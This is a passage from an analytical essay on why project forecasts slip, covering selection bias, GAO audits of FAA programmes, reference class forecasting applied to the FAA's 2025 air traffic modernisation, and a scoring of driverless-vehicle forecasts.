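Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated this effect using 461 proposed Swedish transport projects, treating their listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors to these figures and selected the 100 projects that then looked best. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced an average cost overrun of about 15 per cent. With a standard deviation of 40 per cent and only one project in ten selected, the overrun was almost 40 per cent. Studies of real projects report average overruns between 0 and 50 per cent. But Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors, so the simulation shows only that selection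 could explain the overruns.

Selection also weakens the evidence from railways. Promoters competing for grants have a reason to slant their figures, but funders also choose the plans that look best. Either would make costs higher and traffic lower than forecast.

Choosing plans for their favorable forecasts is a weaker explanation for errors in forecasts made after approval. Once a plan has been chosen, its next forecast no longer has to beat a rival's, so it should be too late about as often as it is too early. Repeated delays, like those of the Advanced Automation System's en route workstations, are better evidence of optimism, misrepresentation or a growing workload.

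### Changes of scope and unstable funding

GAO gave more practical explanations for FAA's problems, naming four main causes in its 2005 audit of 16 major systems. The last column of this table totals the cost increases GAO listed for the systems in each row.

| Cause | Systems affected | Cost increases of those systems |
|---|---|---|
| Less funding than planned | 8 | $0.9 billion |
| New requirements or unplanned work | 7 (8 in GAO's table) | $1.4 billion |
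| Users left out of design | 4 | $2.2 billion |
| Underestimated software | 3 | $1.7 billion |

In its text, GAO counted seven systems with new requirements, but it marked eight in its table. The rows overlap because several systems had more than one cause.

Funding problems were the most common cause, but they seem to have delayed systems more than they raised costs. The three systems for which GAO listed no other cause ran one to four years late, but their combined cost rose by only $87 million, and FAA attributed nearly all of that to a larger scope for one of them. A senior official at the Department of Transportation blamed unstable funding for half of all cost growth. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the eight underfunded systems account for only 27 per cent of the increases. The money column is also a weak guide because a single system, the satellite-based landing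 aid WAAS, makes up $1.5 billion of each of the last two rows.

Three of the four causes delayed OASIS, the flight-planning system. In 2000 it received $10 million of the $21.5 million in its baseline, so programmers worked more slowly and FAA postponed installations. FAA had also bought a commercial product whose weather graphics were inadequate for the specialists using it, and the product needed more extra development than planned. The first site opened four years late, and the shortfall in funding from Congress explains only part of that delay.

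These causes describe what went wrong, but they don't show that the forecasts were reasonable. FAA's baselines were best-case schedules because they assumed that each programme would receive its full planned funding every year, although FAA often had to give lower-priority programmes less. GAO found much the same four causes again in 2012, by which time FAA had good reason to allow for them.

### Bias or a different project?

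Some critics of Flyvbjerg think the whole argument about bias rests on poor data. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence that the planning fallacy explains overruns consists of "methodological artifacts". A common objection is that projects are deliberately changed during design, so the first estimate and the final cost are for different designs. A light railway in Los Angeles, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate.

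Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they will have to pay for later, because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval. In that case, the first estimate was misleading even though the final railway was better. They also defended using the estimate available when the decision was made, because no other estimate could have informed it.

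The Swedish data suggest that much of this dispute is about when the decision is made. Critics of the bias explanation can point to the average overrun after the final go-ahead, which was only 4 per cent for 276 projects completed between 2004 and 2022. Its supporters can cite the 60 per cent rise during planning. Eliasson found that Sweden rarely cancels a project once it enters the national plan, so the real decision comes early, and the 60 per cent rise is the better measure of how far the estimate misled people. Nobody can say how much of that rise reflects bias, because the project files rarely record what each addition cost.

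FAA has a weaker case for blaming scope when it paid more for fewer installations, as it did with STARS, the system for approach facilities. The controllers' extra requirements explain part of the rise in cost, but FAA could have discovered most of them before it signed the contract.

### Can underestimating difficulty be useful?

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman gave a more favorable account of optimistic planning. He argued that people underestimate how hard a project will be and so begin projects they would otherwise have refused. They then find creative solutions, and the project succeeds in ways they hadn't expected. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand and, based on 11 development projects, thought it was typical.

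Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, answered that optimism usually hides low benefits as well as high costs. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, reported that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only about a fifth of 2,062 projects. A paper mill in Pakistan that Hirschman had counted as a success failed shortly after his study.

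The management scholar Lavagnon Ika disagreed. Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they knew on a seven-point scale, and found that just 3 per cent combined high costs with low benefits. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember projects as better than they were, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points as success. The uneven scale can't account for a gap between 3 and 80 per cent, but the reliance on memory might. Measured costs and benefits are better evidence than supervisors' recollections.

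Critics also argued that a narrow count of benefits misses a project's wider effects on the economy. Flyvbjerg cited a review of transport projects in which such effects, where they existed, typically added 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. That would be enough to justify some marginal projects but few bad ones.

Hirschman may still be right about particular projects, but that doesn't make their roadmaps any more reliable, because underestimated costs are part of his theory. A better design inspired by the delay does little for an airline that bought equipment for a service in 2005.

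### Solar power and computer chips

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and had no commercial stake in selling solar panels, made solar projections that were much too low. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, about seven years into a 21-year projection, which gives a slippage ratio of roughly 0.33. In later editions of its annual outlook, the IEA kept projecting that yearly installations would level off, even though they continued to rise.

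The IEA says that it published scenarios, not forecasts, and that its main scenario assumed only existing government policies. This is a fair defence of the installation figures, because later subsidies created much of the demand. It works less well for costs, which other modellers also got wrong. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

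The semiconductor industry's roadmap had a better record on its main subject, the size of the smallest features on a chip. American chipmakers began publishing it in the early 1990s, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. It forecast these sizes, among other things, up to 15 years ahead. Companies that build the machines for printing those features need years to develop a new one, and the roadmap showed them when chipmakers would want to buy it. The 1994 edition expected features of 130 nanometres in 2004, but Intel was already making such chips in 2001. The forecast may have contributed to this, since each chipmaker tried to beat the published date.

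The same roadmap greatly overestimated clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The 2001 edition projected about 6.7 gigahertz for 2007 and almost 29 for 2016. Ordinary desktop processors ran at around 3 gigahertz in 2007 and 4 in 2016. Until the early 2000s, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat under control. Once they could no longer lower the voltage without letting too much current leak, faster clocks would have overheated the chips, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

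Factories make solar panels and chips in enormous numbers, so producers can learn from one batch and improve the next. Each buyer also benefits without waiting for others to buy. Neither is true of an air traffic system that programmers write once and then adapt to 20 centres. GAO's 2005 audit fits this explanation, because FAA had far less trouble with its 30 purchases of ready-made equipment than with its 16 large systems.

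Mass production alone doesn't ensure that a technology will beat its forecast. Chip clock speeds depended on continued reductions in voltage, which stalled. Carmakers could build hydrogen cars in factories, but drivers had few places to refuel them. Solar panels and chips are famous partly because they did so well, so they can't show how often mass-produced technologies beat their forecasts.

### A checklist for reading a roadmap

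A reader often can't tell whether an early date reflects optimism, misrepresentation or selection. To correct the date, it is more important to know the direction of the error than its cause. The next section calculates a discount from the results of past projects, which already include the effects of all three causes. But a discount based on air traffic control projects would have made the IEA's solar projection even less accurate, because that projection was already too low.

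Some signs that a forecast may be wrong are things the roadmap leaves out. When GAO examined four FAA programmes closely in 2012, none had an independent cost estimate and three had no analysis of risk or uncertainty. The table lists these omissions with other signs to look for in a roadmap's text.

| What to look for | What it suggests | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps and a single date, with no range and no similar past project | Planning fallacy, or a most likely date used as an average | Date too early, cost too low |
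| One-off excuses for past delays, and no time set aside for new ones | Planning fallacy | Date too early |
| An author who gains from approval and loses nothing if the forecast fails | Possible misrepresentation | Cost too low, benefit too high |
| Known costs left out, or a later date in an appendix than in the summary | Possible misrepresentation or careless drafting | The less favourable figure is probably closer |
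| A plan that beat many rivals on uncertain estimates | Selection | Cost too low, benefit too high |
| Unsettled requirements, or users who haven't tried the system | Growing scope | Date too early, cost too low |
| A schedule that needs the full budget every year | Unstable funding | Date too early |
| No independent estimate or risk analysis | Unchecked assumptions | Usually too favourable |
| A mass-produced item that is useful to each buyer alone | Room for learning | Growth too low, cost too high |
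| A projection that holds today's policies or sales constant | A cautious scenario | Too low if the market is growing |
| A long trend that depends on something else improving | A possible physical or practical limit | Too high once the limit is reached |

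## Calculating a discount from past programmes

Reference class forecasting corrects the forecast for a new project using the results of similar past projects, called the reference class. The size of the correction is the discount. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned it into a procedure for the British Department for Transport, and other governments have since adopted versions of it.

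### The method step by step

1. Choose the class. The past projects should share the features of the new one that cause delay. Every project that meets the test goes in, including the cancelled ones.
2. List the outcomes. For a schedule, this means working out each project's slippage ratio, counted from the same stage that the new plan has reached.
3. Put the outcomes in order, from best to worst.
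4. Read off the percentiles. The median is the middle result, and the 80th percentile is the value that four in five projects stayed at or below.
5. Adjust the result only if there is evidence that the new project differs from the class in a way that affects the outcome.

Suppose a hospital plans to replace its patient records system in 30 months, and ten similar hospitals have already done so. Their slippage ratios, in order, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 5.0. The median is 1.25, halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the 80th percentile is the eighth, 1.6. The hospital therefore has about an even chance of finishing within 37.5 months and an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 48.

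The average ratio is 1.65, higher than the ratio at eight of the ten hospitals, because one hospital took five times as long as planned. If that hospital had taken ten times as long, the average would rise to 2.15, but the median and the 80th percentile would stay the same. Percentiles can also include a project that never finished, since it can be ranked last without a ratio.

The right percentile depends on what the forecast is for. Say the hospital has to decide how long to keep paying for support on its old system. Each month of support it turns out not to need costs $100,000, and each month it still needs support but has none costs $400,000. The cheapest choice is the percentile given by

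cost of stopping too early ÷ (cost of stopping too early + cost of stopping too late) = 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 80 per cent,

so it should buy 48 months of support. If the two mistakes cost the same, it should use the median.

The last step is the hardest to carry out honestly, because planners nearly always believe their own project is different. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a rule for how far to believe them:

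forecast = class average + *r* × (planners' estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between such planners' past estimates and the actual results. The forecast equals the class average if *r* is 0 and the planners' own estimate if *r* is 1. With a class average of 1.65, a planned ratio of 1.0 and an *r* of 0.2, the forecast is 1.52. Agencies rarely know their *r*, so in practice the test is whether past projects with the supposedly helpful feature did better.

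### How overruns are distributed

The 2004 British study gave its results as uplifts, the percentages to add to a cost estimate to have a given chance of staying within the new total.

| | Past projects | 50% chance | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Railways | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

A bridge or tunnel needs a much smaller uplift than a railway to have a 50 per cent chance of staying within budget, but a larger one to have a 90 per cent chance. A single "typical overrun" for each type would hide this reversal.

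IT projects are more extreme. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives averages for many types of project and the share of projects that went at least 50 per cent over budget. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| | Average overrun | Share at least 50% over | Average overrun of that share | Implied average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
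| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% | about −9% |
| Railways | 39% | 28% | 116% | about 9% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% | about 5% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% | about 0% |

The average IT project runs 73 per cent over budget, but without the worst 18 per cent, the rest come in slightly under budget on average. Adding 73 per cent to every IT budget would therefore be far too much for most projects and far too little for the worst ones. The FAA's record in 2012 was similar, with three programmes accounting for nearly all of the cost increases.

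In 2022 Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that the overruns of 5,392 IT projects follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In some power laws the average never stabilises, however large the sample, because another extreme value can always shift it. The researchers suggested that overruns follow this pattern because the components of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one spreads to others. They showed in a simulation that this could produce the pattern, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

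### Optimism bias uplifts

British officials must add an allowance for optimism when they appraise a public project. The Treasury's figures come from a 2002 study of 50 large projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. For projects that develop equipment or software, the allowance adds 10 to 200 per cent to capital cost and 10 to 54 per cent to duration. Planners start at the upper end and move down as they show they have dealt with particular risks.

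This gives planners a reason to deal with the risks early, but it can also make the estimate too optimistic again, since the people arguing for a smaller uplift are often the ones who want the project. The Department for Transport's guidance long set a fixed uplift for each stage instead. For roads, it was 44 per cent at the first stage, 15 per cent at the second and 3 per cent at the last. The final figure is close to that in Sweden, where costs rose by an average of 4 per cent after the final go-ahead. It would be a poor guide to software like ERAM, which the FAA approved before most of the uncertainty had been resolved.

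One of the first uses of the 2004 figures was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated the cost at £255 million, or about £320 million with contingency. Based on the reference class of railways, the line needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The city opened a shortened line in 2014, three years late, for £776 million. That line combined parts of two planned ones, so the comparison is inexact, but the cost was clearly far beyond the 80th percentile. One project in five should exceed that level, and the method gives little idea how far above it the cost could go.

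### The Brand New Air Traffic Control System

The FAA's latest modernisation programme is a good test for the method because nobody knows yet how it will end. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System in May 2025. That December, DOT (2025) promised the FAA would replace the existing system, including its radar, software and hardware, by the end of 2028. The department also said it would hold the main contractor accountable for missed deadlines.

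The promise has since narrowed. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (September 2026) gives December 2028 as the end of phase 1, which covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, among others. The new software for tracking aircraft and managing traffic is in phase 2, for which FAA has no start or finish date. A scorecard for the 2025 promise should therefore list phase 2 as undated, even if FAA finishes phase 1 on time.

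GAO found that FAA had no integrated master schedule for phase 1, only 11,389 separate project schedules. Different projects were due to install equipment at the same sites, generally without any attempt to limit the disruption to controllers. Officials said they planned to fix this but couldn't say when. FAA also lacked a reliable estimate of the programme's life-cycle cost, which includes running the equipment as well as buying it. Officials gave GAO a figure for each phase 1 programme but not the analysis behind it, and the figures left out the government's own costs and most of the operating costs.

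GAO recommended that FAA produce a full cost estimate and an integrated schedule. The Department of Transportation partially agreed with both recommendations, and GAO replied that FAA should carry them out in full.

The FAA has also made progress. By May 2026, it reported that it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper wires, almost half, with fibre-optic cable.

### Percentiles from the 2012 audit

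May 2025 to December 2028 is 43 months. The first reference class is the 30 FAA programmes in GAO's 2012 audit, which gives start dates, planned completion dates and later completion dates for the 15 that were late. The other 15 were on time or early, so their ratios are 1.0 or less.

| Position among the 30 | Programme | Planned months | Actual or expected months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | On time or early | | | 1.0 or less |
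| 16 | Integrated displays | 85 | 87 | 1.02 |
| 20 | Weather observation network | 97 | 133 | 1.37 |
| 24 | ERAM | 90 | 134 | 1.49 |
| 27 | Airport radar (ASR-11) | 94 | 151 | 1.61 |
| 30 | WAAS | 19 | 188 | 9.89 |

The median lies between positions 15 and 16, at about 1.01, which puts phase 1 within a month of its planned date. The 80th percentile, at position 24, is 1.49. Multiplying the planned 43 months by 1.49 gives 64 months, or September 2030.

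The average ratio is 1.52 if every on-time programme counts as 1.0. Without WAAS, it falls to 1.23. Counting WAAS from 1994 instead of 1998 would lower its ratio, but it would still be the highest, so the 80th percentile wouldn't change.

### Percentiles from the 2005 audit

The second class is the 16 large systems in GAO's 2005 audit. The audit gives most dates only as years, and it gives no completion date for three systems. With those three ranked last, the median lies between the eighth and ninth systems. These are a radar interrogator that FAA expected to finish four years late and the flight-planning system OASIS, which was three years late. The median ratio is between 1.6 and 1.7, depending on which part of the year the dates refer to, which puts the end of phase 1 around spring 2031.

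Dropping the three undated systems, the projects that had gone worst, would cut the median to about 1.3 and bring the forecast forward by a year, to early 2030.

Delays can also be measured in years added to the schedule instead of as a ratio. The median delay among the 16 was 3.5 years, which gives mid-2032. The 15 late programmes in the 2012 audit had a median planned duration of 85 months, twice as long as phase 1, and FAA has shortened phase 1 mainly by speeding up the work. For example, it plans to modernise voice radios nine years earlier than it had intended. This is a fairly strong reason to take the added years seriously. The ratio would be the better measure if phase 1 were short because it involved less work, since its delays should then be shorter too. On the 2012 list, the 80th percentile is a delay of 44 months, which gives August 2032.

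### Why the two audits disagree

The medians are more than two years apart, even though at least seven programmes are in both audits. In 2005 GAO chose unfinished systems, which made late ones more likely to be included. The 2012 list left out two troubled projects and included recently approved programmes whose delays were still growing.

Both lists can be partly corrected. Adding the two missing projects to the 30, ranked last, and using ERAM's actual finish in March 2015 raises the 80th percentile from 1.49 to 1.57, which moves the forecast to December 2030. For the 16, the 2012 audit gives more recent dates for seven systems. Some had improved, such as the ASR-11 radars, which FAA finished in 2010, three years earlier than it had expected in 2005, while others had got worse, such as the radar interrogator, which had slipped from 2008 to 2012. With these dates and ERAM's actual one, the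 median of the 16 is still about 1.6.

| Class | Median ratio | Forecast | 80th percentile ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 programmes, as published | 1.01 | About December 2028 | 1.49 | September 2030 |
| 30 programmes, repaired | 1.07 | March 2029 | 1.57 | December 2030 |
| 16 systems, as published | 1.6–1.7 | About spring 2031 | About 3 | Early 2036 |
| 16 systems, repaired | 1.6 | January 2031 | 2.16 | February 2033 |

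A high percentile is fragile in a small sample. The 2036 forecast depends entirely on WAAS, which happened to rank thirteenth of the 16 programmes. After the repair, a weather system for airports ranks thirteenth, and the forecast moves three years earlier.

Two outside checks give similar dates. The Treasury's uplifts of 10 to 54 per cent would put the end of phase 1 between April 2029 and November 2030, though Mott MacDonald measured the duration of works, not of a whole programme. The FAA's earlier plans were slower still. In May 2024, according to GAO, completion dates for the most worrying air traffic systems were at least 6 to 10 years away, or 2030 at the earliest.

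An airline that can accept being wrong half the time might plan for 2029 or 2030. One that needs to be fairly sure of having the new equipment shouldn't count on it before the end of 2030, and 2032 would be safer.

### Thirteen programmes have to finish

Even these dates may be too early. Each result in the reference class is for one programme, but phase 1 consists of 13, as Ryan reported for AVweb in *Bedford* (2026), and it is complete only when all 13 are.

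If each programme had an 80 per cent chance of finishing by September 2030, and their delays were unrelated, the chance of all 13 finishing by then would be 0.8¹³, or about 5 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would require a 98 per cent chance for each programme, and a list of 30 cases gives almost no information about the 98th percentile. If the 13 always ran late together, the chance of all of them finishing on time would be 80 per cent. The real figure must lie between 5 and 80 per cent, since the programmes share a budget, a main contractor and many of the same sites, but use different equipment.

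The FAA can soften this effect by scheduling some programmes to finish early, which leaves time to spare. It can also drop the slowest sites from a programme's list, as it did with the Terminal Flight Data Manager. That would bring the official completion date forward without helping the dropped sites.

### Is there evidence for an adjustment?

The best reason to expect phase 1 to do better than the reference class is its funding. Lack of funding was the most common cause of trouble among the programmes in the 2005 audit, and in July 2025 Congress gave this programme $12.5 billion at once. Phase 1 also leaves the hardest software for phase 2, and the FAA has usually had much less trouble with replacement equipment than with systems like ERAM.

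The work on the copper network is going well. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency had replaced more than 64 per cent of it by 1 September 2026, Ryan reports. If that percentage refers to the same 5,170 wires, the FAA replaced about 750 over the summer and at that rate could finish the rest by the middle of 2027. The remaining sites may be harder, but that schedule leaves more than a year before the deadline.

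The radars are a much bigger worry. In September 2026 the FAA had completed only 1.6 per cent of the installations, and it moved the finish date back two months to September 2028, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* (2026). Supply problems, tariffs and damaged units caused the delay. Two months is minor, but the FAA has two years to do the remaining 98 per cent of the work, and ERAM also looked as if it would finish on time at this stage.

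FAA bought STARS without enough input from controllers and paid heavily for that mistake, which it may now be repeating. In September 2026 it began limited use around Washington of SMART, an AI-supported tool that predicts congestion from about 200 streams of data and recommends ways to avoid it. Ryan's *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool. However, FAA has started small this time and plans to evaluate SMART before expanding its use. Controllers also won't have to separate aircraft with SMART, since it advises the specialists who manage traffic flow.

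The advance funding and the simpler equipment justify a somewhat earlier date. The missing master schedule justifies a later one, probably by about as much, because it makes clashes between projects at the same site more likely. Nobody has measured how much these features changed past results, so the evidence isn't good enough to move the forecast either way.

### The cost so far

NextGen's cost has risen faster than its schedule has slipped. The first cost figure for the whole system was $31.5 billion, according to Flying's 2025 article *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*.

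| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $31.5 billion | Whole system |
| July 2025 | $12.5 billion | Money from Congress: $9 billion for systems, $3.5 billion for buildings |
| By September 2026 | $10.6 billion | Phase 1 systems |
| By September 2026 | $10.2 billion | Phase 2 systems, without buildings |
| 15 September 2026 | $16 billion | Phase 1 |
| 23 September 2026 | $42.5 billion | Whole system, with a new request for $30 billion |
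| November 2026 | about $62.6 billion | Whole system, with the request raised to $50.1 billion |

Bedford gave the $16 billion figure to a House subcommittee the day after GAO published its report. Ryan doesn't say whether it includes buildings. If it does, the cost of phase 1 has risen by about 13 per cent, from $14.1 billion, but if it covers only systems, the rise is 51 per cent. FAA is paying the extra $3.5 billion from its ordinary equipment budget, so other projects may have to wait. Tariffs add only about $100 million, mostly on radars, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA sees $100 million cost from tariffs on US air traffic control*.

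The request for another $30 billion took the total more than $10 billion above the first estimates (Vasile, *Transportation Secretary Pitches Additional $30 Billion for ATC Upgrades*, 2026). Then, on 13 November, the FAA stopped departures across the country for four or five hours. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting air traffic control had caused a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Within days, Duffy asked for about $50 billion (ABC News, *Duffy asked for $50B for air traffic control after ground stop*, 2026).

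The last row of the table assumes that this request, like the earlier one, comes on top of the $12.5 billion. On that basis, the total has almost doubled in 18 months. But a request isn't a forecast, since a department may ask for more than it expects to get, and it may have added new work. *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 2 December, Senator Tammy Duckworth put her own estimate at $48 billion but complained that a letter of a page and a half "is not a plan". Duffy answered that the FAA had built more in the past year than ever before and that the existing system was breaking. The state of the existing system is a good argument for spending money quickly, but it doesn't make the estimate any more reliable.

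GAO's 2012 list would have been a very poor guide to this increase. The 80th percentile for cost growth on that list is 8 per cent, and the costs of only two of the 30 programmes, WAAS and STARS, rose by more than 23 per cent. The new programme's cost had already risen by 35 per cent in September.

The second step of the method is flawed because it treats estimates from different stages as equivalent. GAO measured the 30 programmes from the estimates FAA submitted for approval after years of analysis, while the $31.5 billion was an early public figure without that analysis. This is like comparing the Swedish roads after their final go-ahead with the same roads when they first entered the national plan. The Treasury's range of 10 to 200 per cent is a better match because officials are meant to apply it to early estimates. It gives $35–95 billion, which is too wide to be much use for a budget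 but includes the current request.

The same mismatch affects the schedule. The planned dates in both of GAO's lists mostly come from approved baselines, while the 2028 promise was made before a baseline was approved. This is another reason to treat the calculated dates as too early rather than too late.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

Few studies have directly tested reference class forecasting. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, project management researchers in Belgium, used data from real projects to compare it with two standard techniques. One simulates a schedule thousands of times with random delays, and the other extrapolates from a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. But the projects were much smaller than a national air traffic system, and it was easier to find close matches for them.

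The best experiment comes from another field, forecasting world politics. In a series of tournaments, Welton Chang and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants about an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases. In each of four years, the trained participants' error scores were 6 to 11 per cent lower than those of untrained participants. The training also covered other techniques, so looking for past cases may account for only part of this fairly modest gain.

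GAO's tables allow a small test. A forecaster in 2005 could have compared ERAM with the other 15 systems in the audit, whose median ratio was between about 1.6 and 1.8. Multiplying ERAM's planned 90 months by the lower figure gives a finish in the second half of 2015, several months after the actual one, whereas FAA's date was wrong by more than four years.

But the same ratio would have predicted a delay of about three years for a system that controls flights over the oceans, which was also on target in 2005 and isn't among the late programmes in the 2012 audit. The students' corrected forecasts for their computer assignments had the same limitation.

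### Objections

Critics of the method point out that the choice of which class of past programmes to use can determine the forecast. Someone who sees phase 1 as a purchase of ready-made equipment would pick the FAA's least troubled programmes and expect it to be on time. Someone who sees it as a national overhaul would pick the 16 large systems and expect it in 2031, and neither view is obviously wrong.

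The usual reply is that every forecast involves such a choice, and here it is at least visible and open to argument. The forecaster can also set the criteria before looking at the results, then publish estimates for several reference classes. If the estimates differ by two years, as those from GAO's two audits do, the gap is a fair measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

Small samples are a more serious difficulty. With only five past projects, there is a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) that all five did better than the true 80th percentile. With 16, the chance is about 3 per cent. A forecaster can enlarge the sample by accepting less similar projects, but then has to show that they behave alike. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues prepared forecasts for road projects in Hong Kong, they had 25 local cases and checked the results against 863 transport projects from elsewhere. The FAA has no comparable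 international list, and few countries have air traffic systems of a similar size.

The third objection is that an uplift encourages spending. If managers and contractors know that a budget includes 57 per cent for overruns, they have less reason to avoid them, so the forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling. Promoters can also lower their first estimate, knowing that officials will add the uplift back.

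Norway has dealt with the first of these problems by separating the forecast from the spending limit. Since 2000, outside reviewers have estimated the range of likely costs for its largest public projects. Parliament usually approves a budget near the 85th percentile, but the agency in charge gets a target near the median, and the ministry holds the difference. About four in five of the first 40 projects stayed within the larger budget, close to the expected 85%, so managers don't seem to have spent the reserve just because it was there. However, the reviewers used detailed risk analysis as well as past projects, so Norway's results are better evidence for holding back the reserve than for using reference classes.

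The FAA could separate dates in the same way, keeping December 2028 as the target for its contractors and giving airlines a later date to plan around, along with the probability of meeting it.

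## Scoring the forecasts for driverless vehicles

Most of the programmes scored so far installed equipment that engineers more or less knew how to build. A driverless car needs software that can handle whatever happens on the road, and in 2012 nobody had written it. Forecasts for driverless vehicles are therefore a closer precedent for other promises about AI, and the target dates for many of these forecasts have passed.

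### Ten forecasts by developers

In September 2012, California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law allowing tests of driverless cars. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He also expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012).

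Carmakers followed with forecasts of their own. Nissan (2013) promised "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". Vision Systems Design's *NASA partners with Nissan on self-driving cars* describes these as cars that could handle nearly all situations, including city driving, but Nissan's own announcement was vaguer, mentioning only "less input from the driver".

Ford made a more precise forecast in August 2016, saying that a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car, rated level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, would be working in a ride-hailing service in 2021 (press release reprinted in Electrek, *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021*, 2016). A level 4 car never needs a human to take over, but it may be limited to certain areas or conditions. Ford's car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and consumers would be able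 to buy one later (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). BMW and Volvo planned driverless cars for the same year (The Christian Science Monitor, *Look ma, no hands*). In September 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless fleets would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

In November 2017 General Motors (GM), which owned the driverless-car company Cruise, told investors to expect "commercial launch at scale" in 2019 (Engadget, 2017). GM meant fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities, according to Insurance Journal (2017). In March 2018 Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project, agreed to put its system into up to 20,000 Jaguars. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said the cars could serve "a potential one million trips per day". In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis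 on the road the next year.

Truck developers made their promises later. In July 2020, TuSimple planned to run driverless freight across the United States by 2024. A year later, Aurora told investors it would launch its driverless trucks by the end of 2023.

In the table, a promise for a given year is due at the end of that year, and the ratios for unfinished promises are calculated up to December 2026.

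| Forecast | Promise | Result | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Open to people by September 2017 | Driverless taxis open to anyone in Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.62 |
| Google, 2012 | Commercially available by September 2022 | Available as a taxi, October 2020 | 0.81 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several models by 2020 | None | At least 1.82 |
| Ford, 2016 | High-volume ride-hailing car in 2021 | Abandoned in October 2022 | Never delivered |
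| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides by September 2021 | A few per cent at most | At least 2.05 |
| GM, 2017 | Several dense cities, at scale, in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022; abandoned in December 2024 | 2.2 for the first paid ride; scale never delivered |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022 | About 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 | At least 1.84 |
| Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First few cars without staff on board in January 2026 | 4.05 for the first; at least 4.6 for the million |
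| TuSimple, 2020 | Nationwide driverless freight by 2024 | Test runs in December 2021; left the US market | Never delivered |
| Aurora, 2021 | Driverless freight by the end of 2023 | Dallas to Houston, April 2025 | 1.55 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Waymo began carrying selected members of the public in April 2017, with an employee at the wheel, so a lenient scorer could say Brin's first forecast came true on time. Brin's second forecast fails if "commercially available" means people can buy the car. Waymo's agreement with Jaguar was for "up to" 20,000 cars, which is more a maximum than a forecast, although investors and journalists treated it as a forecast.

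Ford's forecast was wrong about Ford but roughly right about the industry, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service 14 months before Ford's deadline. The forecast was therefore more useful to a city planning its streets, which would care when any company's driverless taxis arrived, than to a Ford shareholder.

The ten forecasts aren't a random sample, since people tend to remember the most confident ones. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, gave a more careful forecast in 2016. He said driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, and that both were partly true because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads.

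### Two sceptics, by the same rules

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, many in the form "no earlier than". He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021, even with fixed pick-up points. Waymo opened one in the Phoenix suburbs about three months before 2021. He also expected no such service in ten big cities before 2025, which was correct, as Waymo reached ten in 2026.

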